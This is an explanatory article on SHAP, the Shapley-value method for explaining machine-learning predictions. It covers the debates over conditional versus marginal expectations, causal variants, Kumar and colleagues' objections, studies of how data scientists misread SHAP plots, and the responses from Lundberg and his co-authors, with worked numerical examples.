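# Criticisms of Scott Lundberg's SHAP and the responses from its authors

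## What SHAP computes and what its authors claimed for it

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of machine learning models, and the open-source Python package that implements it has the same name. For a single prediction, it produces a feature attribution, which is a number for each input feature that measures how much the feature contributed. If a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30% when the average applicant's is 12%, SHAP divides the 18-percentage-point difference among income, age, existing debts and the model's other inputs. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Lee reports more than 50,000 citations for the paper in slides on the National Academies website.

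Lundberg was then a doctoral student working with Lee at the University of Washington. He finished his doctorate in 2019 and became a senior researcher at Microsoft Research, as the university's Allen School reported in *Seeing the forest for the trees* (2020). By 2025 he was at Microsoft AI, where he co-wrote *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) with Nori, Daswani and colleagues. Lee is a professor of computer science who works on explainable AI and its uses in biology and medicine, according to the Lee Lab's *CV* page. In the abstract of a talk at Microsoft, *Explainable AI for Science and Medicine*, Lundberg traced SHAP to problems the group had met in medical machine learning.

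The 2017 paper starts from a tension between accuracy and interpretability. A linear model is easy to interpret because each feature has one coefficient. Ensembles of decision trees and deep neural networks often predict better on large datasets, but people can't tell from their parameters why they made a given prediction. Researchers had already proposed several ways to attribute such predictions to features, and Lundberg and Lee observed that it was unclear how these methods were related or when to prefer one over another.

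They showed that six of them share one form. Among the six were LIME, which fits a simple linear model in the neighbourhood of the prediction, and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a neural network relative to a reference input. Three others already used Shapley values. Each method explains a prediction with a sum,

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

where M is the number of features, z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is missing, and φᵢ is the feature's attribution. Lundberg and Lee named this class additive feature attribution methods. The six methods differ in the φ's they arrive at, so the natural thing to ask is whether some choice of φ's is better than the rest.

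### The Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee took their answer from cooperative game theory. A game in this sense is a set N of M players together with a function v that assigns a payoff v(S) to every coalition S, that is, to every subset of the players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a survey with Lundberg and Lee among its authors, use the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come in. How should the company divide the profit? What an employee adds depends on who is already there. Lloyd Shapley's solution, from 1953, was to let the players join one at a time, record what each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order of joining:

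φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all coalitions S that exclude player i. The bracketed term is i's marginal contribution to S. The fraction is the share of the M! joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, since the players before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after i in (M − |S| − 1)! ways.

This formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the payments to add up to the payoff of the full coalition minus that of the empty one. Symmetry requires that two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same payment, and the dummy axiom requires that a player who never adds anything receives nothing. Additivity, which critics of SHAP later questioned, requires that when one game is the sum of two others, each player's payment is the sum of the payments in those two. The economist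 H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that additivity can be replaced with a monotonicity condition, which requires that a player's payment never falls when their marginal contributions rise or stay the same. Lundberg and Lee built on Young's version.

### Three properties and one solution

Lundberg and Lee asked an additive attribution to have three properties. Local accuracy means that φ₀ and the attributions of the known features add up to the model's output f(x). Missingness means that a feature already absent from the input gets an attribution of zero; Lundberg later called this property trivial, since every earlier method had it. Consistency concerns two models, f and f′. If making feature i known raises the output of f′ by at least as much as that of f, whichever other features are known, then the attribution of feature i must be at least as large under f′ as under f.

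Theorem 1 of the paper states that only one additive attribution has all three properties, and that its φ's are the Shapley values. Any method in the class that yields other numbers must therefore violate local accuracy, consistency or both. Lundberg and Lee called this a strong incentive for all additive methods to use SHAP values. The theorem assumes a given rule for turning a pattern of known and missing features into something the model can evaluate, and does not determine which rule to use.

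The argument depends mostly on consistency, and Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, gave an example of a method that lacks it. Model A is a small decision tree that outputs a risk of 80 when a patient has both fever and cough and 0 otherwise. With the four combinations equally common, its average output is 20. Model B is the same except that a cough always adds 10, so its average is 25 and its output for a patient with both symptoms is 90. An earlier method for trees, due to Saabas, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature at that split. For a patient with both symptoms, model A splits on fever first, so the average goes from 20 to 40 to 80 and cough receives 40. Model B splits on cough first, so the average goes from 25 to 50 to 90 and cough receives only 25, even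 though it has a larger effect in this model. Shapley values give cough 30 in model A and 35 in model B, and give fever 30 in both.

Lundberg and Lee also appealed to human intuition. In 2017 they gave online participants two small credit-assignment problems. In one, three men with scores of 5, 4 and 0 win $5 because their highest score is 5. Shapley's formula splits the money $3, $2 and $0. In the other, a sickness score is higher when a patient has only one of two symptoms than when the patient has both. The most common answers, from 52 people on the first problem and 30 on the second, agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. For model A above, 34 people divided the 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough, most often equally. These small studies used very simple models, and they tested whether SHAP divides credit as people would, not whether SHAP values help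 people understand a complex model.

The claims grew somewhat as the method developed. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) called Shapley values "optimal", meaning that no other attribution within a large class of methods keeps the desired properties. They also reported that their algorithm for trees outperformed the alternatives across a benchmark of 21 measures of explanation quality.

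### Turning a model into a game

Shapley's formula needs a payoff for every coalition. In a company, one could conceivably observe these payoffs on days when only some of the staff turn up. But a trained model takes a complete list of feature values, so it has no output for "income is 40,000, everything else unknown". To apply the formula, someone must first supply a value function, which is a rule for assigning the model an output when only some features are known.

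One way to handle missing features is to retrain the model without them, but this requires a separate model for each of the 2^M subsets of the M features, and the result doesn't explain any one of those models in particular. Another is to replace each missing feature with a fixed value such as zero, but then the result depends on what zero represents. Chen and colleagues give an example of a linear model in which the attribution of sex for a male subject is zero when men are coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes women as 0.

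Both common solutions average the model's output over many possible values of the missing features, but they differ in where those values come from. Here x_S denotes the known values and R denotes the remaining features.

The conditional, or observational, expectation is v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. It averages the model's output over the missing features given the known ones, so it keeps the correlations in the data. If a person's weight is known and their body mass index is missing, it averages only over values of the index that fit that weight.

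The marginal expectation, also called interventional, is v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ], with X_R drawn from its own distribution regardless of x_S. This breaks the correlations between known and missing features, so it pairs the same person with body mass indices from the whole population, including some that nobody of that weight could have.

When the features are independent the two expectations coincide, which makes an independent case the easiest place to see the formula at work. Take two features x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model

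f = 10x₁ + 4x₁x₂

explained at the input (1, 1). With nothing known, the average output is 6, since 10x₁ averages 5 and 4x₁x₂ averages 1. If only x₁ = 1 is known, the output is 10 plus 4 times the average of x₂, so v(1) = 12. If only x₂ = 1 is known, the output is 14 or 0 with equal probability, so v(2) = 7. With both known, v(1,2) = 14. There are two joining orders:

| Order of joining | Added by x₁ | Added by x₂ |
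|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 12 − 6 = 6 | 14 − 12 = 2 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 14 − 7 = 7 | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| Average (attribution) | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The attributions sum to 8, which is 14 − 6, as local accuracy requires. Additivity lets us get the same numbers by attributing each term separately. The term 10x₁ is 5 above its average, all of which goes to x₁. The term 4x₁x₂ is 3 above its average, which the two features share equally.

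If the model and the input stay the same but the features are perfectly correlated, so that x₂ always equals x₁, the average output becomes 7. Under the conditional expectation, knowing either feature means knowing both, so v(1) = v(2) = 14 and each feature receives 3.5. Under the marginal expectation, v(1) is still 12 and v(2) is still 7, so the attributions are 6 and 1. Both pairs sum to 7 and are Shapley values with every property in Theorem 1, but for different games.

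### The algorithms, and the assumption of independence

Computing Shapley values exactly from the formula requires a payoff for each of the 2^M coalitions, which is infeasible for models with more than a few dozen features. The SHAP package therefore contains several algorithms, including KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP. KernelSHAP works on any model. It evaluates the model on a sample of coalitions and recovers the Shapley values as the coefficients of a weighted linear regression. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to avoid the exponential sum, and in 2018 Lundberg and colleagues used it to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. DeepSHAP quickly approximates the values for neural networks by passing contributions backwards through the layers, much as DeepLIFT does.

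KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP average over missing features by replacing them with values from a background dataset. The KernelSHAP documentation gives the example of a dataset of all zeros, in which case "missing" means zero. The choice of background data can change the explanation. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explained a neural network's mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man. With the general population as background data, the explanation put heavy emphasis on his age and sex. With only older men, the effect of sex disappeared, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. Chen, Lundberg and Lee regard this as useful because each background sample corresponds to a different question about the same prediction.

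Filling in missing values from a background sample, without checking whether they fit the known ones, amounts to computing the marginal expectation. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 theory instead defines SHAP values as "the Shapley values of a conditional expectation function of the original model". A few lines later, they approximate the conditional expectation with the marginal one by assuming that features are independent, an assumption KernelSHAP relies on. They then offer a further simplification that also assumes a linear model.

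The reason was practical. Estimating a conditional expectation directly requires data points that match the known values, and these soon run out. As Chen and colleagues point out, hardly anyone in a dataset will be exactly 5.879 feet tall, let alone share several other measurements. Lundberg and Lee have since acknowledged the gap. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which they co-wrote, states that the 2017 paper formulates SHAP with the observational expectation but in practice approximates it with the interventional one.

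Given background data, TreeSHAP computes the marginal expectation. Without background data, it roughly estimates the conditional expectation by following the tree and taking both branches wherever a split depends on a missing feature, weighting each branch by how many training examples went down it. In their 2019 paper on trees, Lundberg and colleagues noted that one can compute Shapley values from any value function, and they reserved the name "SHAP values" for those that use conditional expectations. By that definition, KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values when the features are independent, but marginal Shapley values when they are correlated. The two can differ substantially, as in the example above (6 and 1 against 3.5 and 3.5).

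## Janzing's causal objection and Lundberg's reply

The gap between SHAP's theory and its software can be closed either by estimating conditional expectations properly or by dropping the conditional definition and keeping what the software already computes. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued for the second option in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. In their view, Lundberg and Lee had started from the wrong quantity and then, for convenience, approximated it with the right one. They objected to the theory and to attempts to "improve" the package by bringing it closer to that theory.

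### The argument from intervention

The three authors, who worked at Amazon Research in Tübingen, built on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. Someone who learns that a patient is heavy will expect a high body mass index too. Someone who types a higher weight into a model's input leaves the index in the next field as it was. Their argument has three premises:

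1. A model's inputs cause its output.
2. A feature's contribution is the effect of setting that input to its actual value. To drop the other features is therefore to intervene on the known inputs and leave the rest alone.
3. Setting some inputs does not change the others, which keep their usual joint distribution.

It follows that the value function should be

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

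where "do" marks an intervention. The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. Janzing and colleagues said that Datta, Sen and Zick had already published these ideas, at least implicitly, in 2016, before SHAP existed.

Janzing and colleagues can treat a model's inputs as causes of its output without knowing how weight, age and illness affect one another in the world, because they use separate symbols for a patient's true weight and the number the model receives. The claim that a contribution must be the effect of an intervention is easier to dispute. An analyst might instead want to know which facts about a patient help predict the model's output, and the conditional expectation suits that purpose.

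Their main example is a model that ignores one of its two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. For the input (1, 1), the payoffs and attributions are:

| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₂ known | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of x₁ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
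| Attribution of x₂ | 1/4 | 0 |

The conditional version gives x₂ a score of x₁/2 − 1/4, which is never zero, although the model doesn't use x₂. The dummy axiom still holds because it applies to the game rather than the model, and in the conditional game x₂ contributes when it joins first, since x₁ can be inferred from it. So the axioms used to justify Shapley values don't guarantee that an unused feature gets a score of zero. Sundararajan and Najmi had made the same observation earlier in 2019, without the causal argument.

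### Two benchmarks

Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on linear models, defining a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from its average, αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). They first simulated Gaussian data with 3 and with 10 features, setting one coefficient to zero in the smaller case and three in the larger. They then used a dataset of smartphone sensor readings with 561 features and 10,299 rows. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained a randomly chosen row. The marginal scores came closer to the true contributions on both the simulated and the sensor data. In the simulations, they were most precise for the features with zero coefficients.

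These tests add little to the argument because their benchmark, αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), is exactly the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. The marginal scores could therefore miss it only through sampling error, while the conditional scores were bound to miss it whenever the features were correlated. Anyone who doubts that the marginal expectation is the right target will doubt the benchmark for the same reason.

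Janzing and colleagues most wanted to head off work from the Norwegian Computing Center. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2021, preprint 2019), Aas, Jullum and Løland kept the conditional definition. They reasoned that v(S) should resemble the model's prediction when only the features in S are known, and that the conditional expectation is the best estimate of that prediction under squared error. In their view, KernelSHAP's one weakness is that it assumes features are independent. Real features seldom are, so KernelSHAP averages over unrealistic cases, and they warned that its explanations "may be very misleading" even for a linear model.

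Their remedy keeps the rest of KernelSHAP but draws the missing values from an estimated conditional distribution. One version assumes that the data are Gaussian, and another weights each training example by how closely it matches the known values. They released the method as an R package, shapr, and reported more accurate approximations to "the true Shapley values", meaning the conditional ones, on a range of linear and non-linear models. Each side measured accuracy against its own definition, so neither set of experiments could show which definition was better.

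### Lundberg's reply

Janzing and colleagues thanked both Lundberg and Løland for feedback on their paper. The public answer, almost certainly written by Lundberg, came in a GitHub discussion titled *TreeSHAP is not exact*. A user had built a dataset and a one-tree model that treated two features identically, and found that TreeSHAP gave them unequal scores. Another user had tagged Lundberg's account just before the reply, and the writer refers to a point he left out of "the final NIPS paper", meaning the 2017 paper, and to "our Nature MI paper", the journal version of the work on trees.

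Lundberg granted that features are never really independent, so assuming independence may look like a terrible approximation. But he wrote that one can also break the dependence between features for causal reasons, and that he regretted leaving this out of the 2017 paper. He pointed to Janzing and colleagues for a fuller account. The 2017 paper presents the marginal expectation only as an approximation, so his own statement is the only evidence that he had the causal reading in mind at the time.

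In a later comment in the thread, Lundberg gave his own argument, about a model that depends on only one of two perfectly correlated features. In Janzing's example, f = x₁ and f = x₂ give the same output for every input that occurs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and differ only on off-distribution inputs such as (1, 0). A method that evaluates the model only on inputs that occur in the data therefore cannot determine which feature the model uses. Lundberg concluded that when features are correlated, an explanation can be "true to the model" or "true to the data", but not both.

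The two sides agreed only in part. Janzing and colleagues regard the conditional expectation as a mistake, whereas Lundberg treats it as the answer to a different question. In the abstract of the version published in 2020, Janzing and colleagues still said their conclusion contradicted the view of SHAP's authors.

### What TreeExplainer does now

The software changed too. In a footnote, Janzing and colleagues mention that TreeExplainer, the part of the package that runs TreeSHAP, "has meanwhile been changed accordingly", and Lundberg confirmed on GitHub that it used the interventional method by default. SHAP's current documentation cites their paper as the source of its causal rules for handling dependent features. Since version 0.47, however, the default setting has been "auto", which uses the interventional method only if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, TreeExplainer uses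 the older path-dependent method, which weights a tree's branches by their training examples.

Lundberg and colleagues presented the path-dependent method in 2018 as a way of estimating the conditional expectation. How well does it do that? The model from the earlier example, f = 10x₁ + 4x₁x₂, gives an idea. Suppose that x₂ almost always equals x₁, and that two decision trees both compute this function exactly but split on the features in a different order. At the input (1, 1) the attributions are approximately:

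| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Marginal | 6 | 1 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on x₁ first | 7 | 0 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on x₂ first | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The path-dependent scores match neither definition, and they change with the tree's layout even though the two trees give the same output for every input. The interventional variant doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the model's input-output function, as *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out.

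Several groups have criticised the path-dependent method on similar grounds. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) traces the error to the algorithm not dividing by the probability of the known values. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) measured the error in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*. They trained a random forest on 10,000 simulated rows with five features, intended to have pairwise correlations of 0.7, and compared the method's scores with the exact conditional values for 1,000 new cases. The relative errors of the five scores added up to 3.31 on average, or about 66% per feature. Their own estimator reduced the total to 0.90, but it took about a minute on a census dataset that TreeSHAP explained in three seconds. TreeSHAP did well when the features were independent.

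SHAP's authors do not contest this. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues call the path-dependent method a biased estimator of conditional Shapley values. TreeExplainer still uses this method when a user passes it only a model.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Lundberg and Lee developed the reply in detail with Hugh Chen and Joseph Janizek in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). By then, Elizabeth Kumar and co-authors had argued that both expectations fail. Chen and colleagues answered that each is right for some purposes and gave three examples from real data.

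In the first example, Chen and colleagues used a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index. The marginal method gives the index a score of zero because the model doesn't use it. The conditional method gives it substantial importance because it is correlated with features the model does use, and the other features' scores shrink as a result. Whether the index appears in the explanation thus depends on whether the analyst thought to include it. Chen and colleagues suggest this could help detect bias, since a model may rely on a protected characteristic through its correlates, but they add that a simple correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

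Chen and colleagues intended the loan experiment to show the strengths of the marginal method. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the marginal ranking.

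This result was close to inevitable because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features. Setting feature i to its average μᵢ lowers the log odds by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient, and this amount is the feature's marginal Shapley value. If an applicant's marginal scores are 0.8 for debt and 0.3 for income, setting debt to its average lowers the log odds by 0.8, and then doing the same for income lowers them by 0.3. No other ranking can lower them faster. Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation. The experiment illustrates what marginal scores mean for a linear model, but showing that they help applicants more would require a different test, such as one on a non-linear model.

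In the third example, the model is only a means of learning about nature. Chen and colleagues took gene expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and so tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. When they ranked the genes by average attribution, the conditional scores recovered more of the 40 causal genes than the marginal scores at every position in the list, and both did better than chance. Conditional scores share credit within a correlated group, so a causal gene that the Lasso had dropped could still rank highly.

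This is better evidence than the loan experiment because the 40 genes provide a ground truth, which neither definition of the Shapley value supplies. But when Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features, marginal scores recovered about as many causal genes as conditional scores had with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while estimating the conditional expectations had taken six hours on a laptop. A researcher who can choose the model can therefore get the benefit without conditional SHAP, although someone auditing an existing model does not have that choice.

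All the models were linear, the simulated drug response was a linear sum, and the conditional scores relied on a Gaussian assumption. Chen and colleagues left other kinds of model to future work. They also conceded a good deal to Janzing, writing that being true to the model is the best choice for most applications of explainable AI.

### Causes outside the model

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) agree with Janzing that dropping features means intervening in Pearl's sense, but they reject his separation of the model's inputs from the features in the world. They argue that if season affects temperature, setting the season should change the temperatures used in the average.

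In their example, a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, and two days are both 13 °C, one in winter and one in autumn. Marginal Shapley values explain both predictions identically and attribute nothing to season, yet 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Suppose, for illustration, that each degree adds 10 rentals, the yearly average is 10 °C, and the typical temperature is 2 °C in winter and 15 °C in autumn. Both predictions are then 30 rentals above average. Causal Shapley values split that difference into −40 for season and +70 for temperature on the winter day, and +25 for season and +5 for temperature on the autumn day.

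Conditional Shapley values would be the same here, but they would also be the same if season and temperature shared a common cause, in which case the causal Shapley value for season would be zero. To compute causal Shapley values, however, the analyst has to know at least part of the causal structure. In the 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues object that this structure is unknown in the vast majority of applications, and they recommend marginal and conditional values as more practical. Lundberg had explored a causal approach himself as a co-author of Shapley Flow, which assigns credit to the links in a causal graph.

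### The debate since

In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) made Janzing's objection more precise. He showed that, for two features, the conditional Shapley value is the average of two causal ones, one computed as if x₁ caused x₂ and the other as if x₂ caused x₁. He concluded that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and is "fundamentally unsound", whereas the marginal approach has only practical problems, such as models that extrapolate badly. This conclusion follows if the scores are supposed to be causal, but it has less force against Aas and colleagues, who ask what we can learn about the prediction from the known features.

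*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) seeks a compromise by keeping the interventions but evaluating the model only on realistic inputs. Work on causal graphs continues in papers such as *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026).

In practice, the marginal expectation has become the usual choice. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most commonly used packages adopt it, and develops its statistical theory only for that case. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several versions and rated as clearest one that goes further and treats every missing feature as independent of all the others, though their clarity ratings say little about accuracy. Work on the conditional expectation also continues. The shapr package now offers a broad range of conditional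 estimators, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) supplies the confidence intervals they had lacked.

Few people now think anyone will prove that one expectation is right for every purpose. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and ask researchers to report theirs, including the value function. For TreeExplainer at its default setting, that means reporting whether they supplied background data.

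## Kumar's objections to Shapley values as importance scores

Janzing and Aas disagreed about which expectation to use, but both kept the Shapley value. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argued that the Shapley value is a poor general measure of importance with either expectation. They devoted the first half of the paper to mathematics and the second to what people want from an explanation.

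### A copied feature changes the scores

Kumar and colleagues call the choice of expectation a catch-22. The marginal expectation requires running the model on off-distribution inputs, about which it may have learned little. The conditional expectation avoids this, but it makes the scores depend on which features the analyst counts as players.

The model f = A·B, where A and B are independent and each averages zero, is a simple case of their algebra. At A = 2 and B = 3, its output is 6. The expected output is 0 when neither feature is known, and also when only one is known, because the other averages zero. Whichever feature is added second therefore contributes the whole 6, so each receives 3 when averaged over the two orders.

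Adding a feature C that is an exact copy of B changes the scores, although every prediction stays the same. Under the conditional expectation, knowing C is as good as knowing B, so the payoff reaches 6 as soon as A and either copy are known. A adds the 6 in the four of the six joining orders where it doesn't come first. B adds it only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. The scores are now 4 for A and 1 each for B and C. By these scores, A has gone from equal to B to four times as important, and the two copies together receive only 2, where B alone received 3.

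Kumar and colleagues point out that this could change the result of a fairness audit. Suppose B is a sensitive feature such as ethnicity and C is a postcode that matches it perfectly. Ethnicity will score 1 if the auditor includes the postcode and 3 if the auditor leaves it out.

Kumar and colleagues consider a fix by Frye, Feige and Rowat, who use causal knowledge to restrict the joining orders. If B is known to cause C, only orders in which B precedes C count. Kumar and colleagues write that the copy, C, then receives nothing and the other scores return to what they were before C was added. In this example, with equal weight on the three remaining orders, C does receive 0, but the other scores don't return to their earlier values, since A still receives 4 and B receives 2. Kumar and colleagues object instead that the fix makes the scores sensitive to how much the analyst knows about the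 causes.

Lundberg's co-authors Chen and colleagues replied in 2020 that the right expectation depends on the question. This works for a user who wants to be true to the model, because the marginal expectation assigns 0 to C, the unused copy, and 3 each to A and B. But a user who has good reason to choose the conditional expectation must still decide whether B and C are one feature or two, and knowing the question doesn't settle that. Treating exact copies as a single player restores the 3 and 3, but it is less clear what to do with two features with a correlation of 0.8.

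### Equal shares for a product

Kumar and colleagues object to additivity, the axiom about sums of games. Their objection applies even when all features are independent and the two expectations are therefore equal. They argue that the sum of two games doesn't mean much, and they quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

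Without additivity, other rules for dividing the payoff become possible, such as giving nothing to players who never add anything and equal shares to everyone else. In a linear model where income contributes 7 and age contributes 1, each would get 4, which is useless as a measure of importance. Additivity excludes this rule, and for linear models the Shapley value gives the sensible answer of 7 and 1.

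For products, however, the Shapley value behaves just like the excluded rule. If a model multiplies d independent features that all average zero, the payoff is 0 until every feature is known, so each feature receives f(x)/d whatever its value. In the example above, A = 2 and B = 3 received 3 each. They would also receive 3 each at A = 0.1 and B = 60, even though adding 1 to A would then raise the output by 60 and adding 1 to B by 0.1.

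Equal shares have some justification here. If either feature is missing, the expected output is 0, so both are equally indispensable, and most of the people whom Lundberg and colleagues asked about fever and cough also split the credit equally. The result is a somewhat special case, because it requires averages of zero. If A and B both average 1, the scores at A = 2 and B = 3 are 2 and 3.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem relies on consistency rather than additivity, so rejecting additivity as an assumption is not enough to reject their argument. But this doesn't answer the objection based on the product example, because the Shapley values are the same whichever axioms they are derived from. Choosing the expectation to fit the question doesn't answer it either, because the conditional and interventional expectations give the same scores in this example.

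### Contrasts and advice

In the second half of the paper, Kumar and colleagues draw on Tim Miller's review of how people explain things to each other, which found that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values can be read as explaining why the output is f(x) rather than the average output, but the average may be an output that no case has. If a model gives half of all applicants a score of 0 and the other half a score of 1, nobody expects an applicant to get the average score of 0.5.

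People are also selective about causes. In an example from Miller's review, a species of beetle grows long wings if it is kept at certain temperatures and has either of two mutations. When people contrast a long-winged beetle with a short-winged one, they prefer to cite the temperature, which all long-winged beetles have in common, even if they know which mutation was involved. Shapley values instead divide the credit equally between the mutation and the temperature when a long-winged beetle with one mutation is compared with a beetle that has neither that mutation nor the right temperature.

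Someone refused a loan may want to know what to change, and Kumar and colleagues use a model with a single input to show how a Shapley value could mislead them. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and its average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the Shapley value for x is +2. This is the highest possible output, and raising x to 2 would lower it to 1. But because the Shapley value is positive and x is above average, the person might conclude that a higher x would be better.

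Replacing the average with a more desirable comparison case doesn't solve this in models with several features, because changing one input to its value in the comparison case corresponds to only one of the marginal contributions that go into the score. Methods that search directly for changes that would alter a decision, such as the counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues, suit this purpose better.

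The mistake comes from treating one person's score as a slope. The SHAP package's scatter plots help somewhat by showing a feature's score against its value for many people. If the model has only one input, the score is f(x) minus the average prediction, so the plot would have a visible peak at x = 1.

### How data scientists read SHAP plots

Kumar and colleagues also doubted that SHAP helps people judge whether a model is acceptable. Their main evidence was *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study by Kaur, Nori and colleagues of how data scientists use two tools. One was the SHAP package, applied to an ensemble of decision trees. The other was a generalised additive model (GAM), which can be plotted directly because it adds up separate functions of each feature.

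Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted such problems in a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. For instance, they set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the mean. They then watched 11 data scientists explore the data and model, five of them with SHAP. Only four of the 11 noticed the problem with age, and participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average. Yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

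Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, 97 of whom saw SHAP plots. For about half of the participants, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This lowered confidence in the model but didn't significantly change how ready people thought it was for deployment. Across all conditions, about two-thirds rated its readiness highly. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant in a plot of a single prediction, and over half didn't understand it at all. Those two figures combine SHAP and GAM users, but SHAP users read their plots less accurately and found the task more demanding.

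The study by Kaur and colleagues is good evidence that people misread SHAP plots. It is weaker evidence against Shapley values, because GAM users over-trusted their tool too, and without a group that used no tool, the study could not show whether SHAP left people worse off. Kaur and colleagues thank Lundberg for feedback, and he later worked on the problem of misuse himself.

### Lundberg's own warnings

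Lundberg co-wrote an article in SHAP's documentation with four Microsoft colleagues. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so that they knew the true effect of every feature. They trained a tree ensemble to predict renewals from eight features, but hid two important facts from it: how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs they had met. All three of the features that SHAP ranked highest were misleading as guides to action:

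| Feature | Relation to renewal in the SHAP plots | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | Negative | Small positive |
| Advertising spend | Positive | None |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None |

Customers who need the product report more bugs and also renew more often, while the sales team gives the largest discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. The model correctly used these patterns for prediction, but adding bugs would not increase renewals. SHAP came close to the true effect of the state of the economy, which was independent of the other features.

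Dillon and colleagues recommend causal methods for such questions. One is double machine learning, which predicts both advertising and renewals from the other features, then tests whether the unexplained parts of the two are related. It correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewals. But it wrongly found that discounts had a large negative effect, because nobody had measured how much customers needed the product. Dillon and colleagues recommend experiments when a factor like this is unmeasured.

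Their warning is that a user in the simulation may be right about the model but wrong about the customers. In the quadratic example, the user instead misjudges how the model would respond to a change.

Many researchers make this second mistake. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. In the paper's simulations, SHAP scores often failed to match even the sign of a feature's true effect, although the true relationship was linear. In a linear model, a feature's score is its coefficient times its difference from its average, so a feature with a positive effect gets a negative score when its value is below average. If each extra year of age adds 2 to the output, someone three years younger than average gets a score of −6 for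 age. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each score by the feature's difference from its average, which improves the match but doesn't make SHAP safe for drawing conclusions about the data.

Lundberg also co-authored a paper on the bar charts that SHAP users often look at first. These charts rank each feature by the average absolute value of its scores across the whole dataset. A feature that scores 10 for one person in ten and 0 for the rest therefore ranks level with one that scores 1 for everybody. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) reports a real case in census data. Capital gains ranked third, with an average of 0.73 against 0.43 for weekly working hours, but were among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours.

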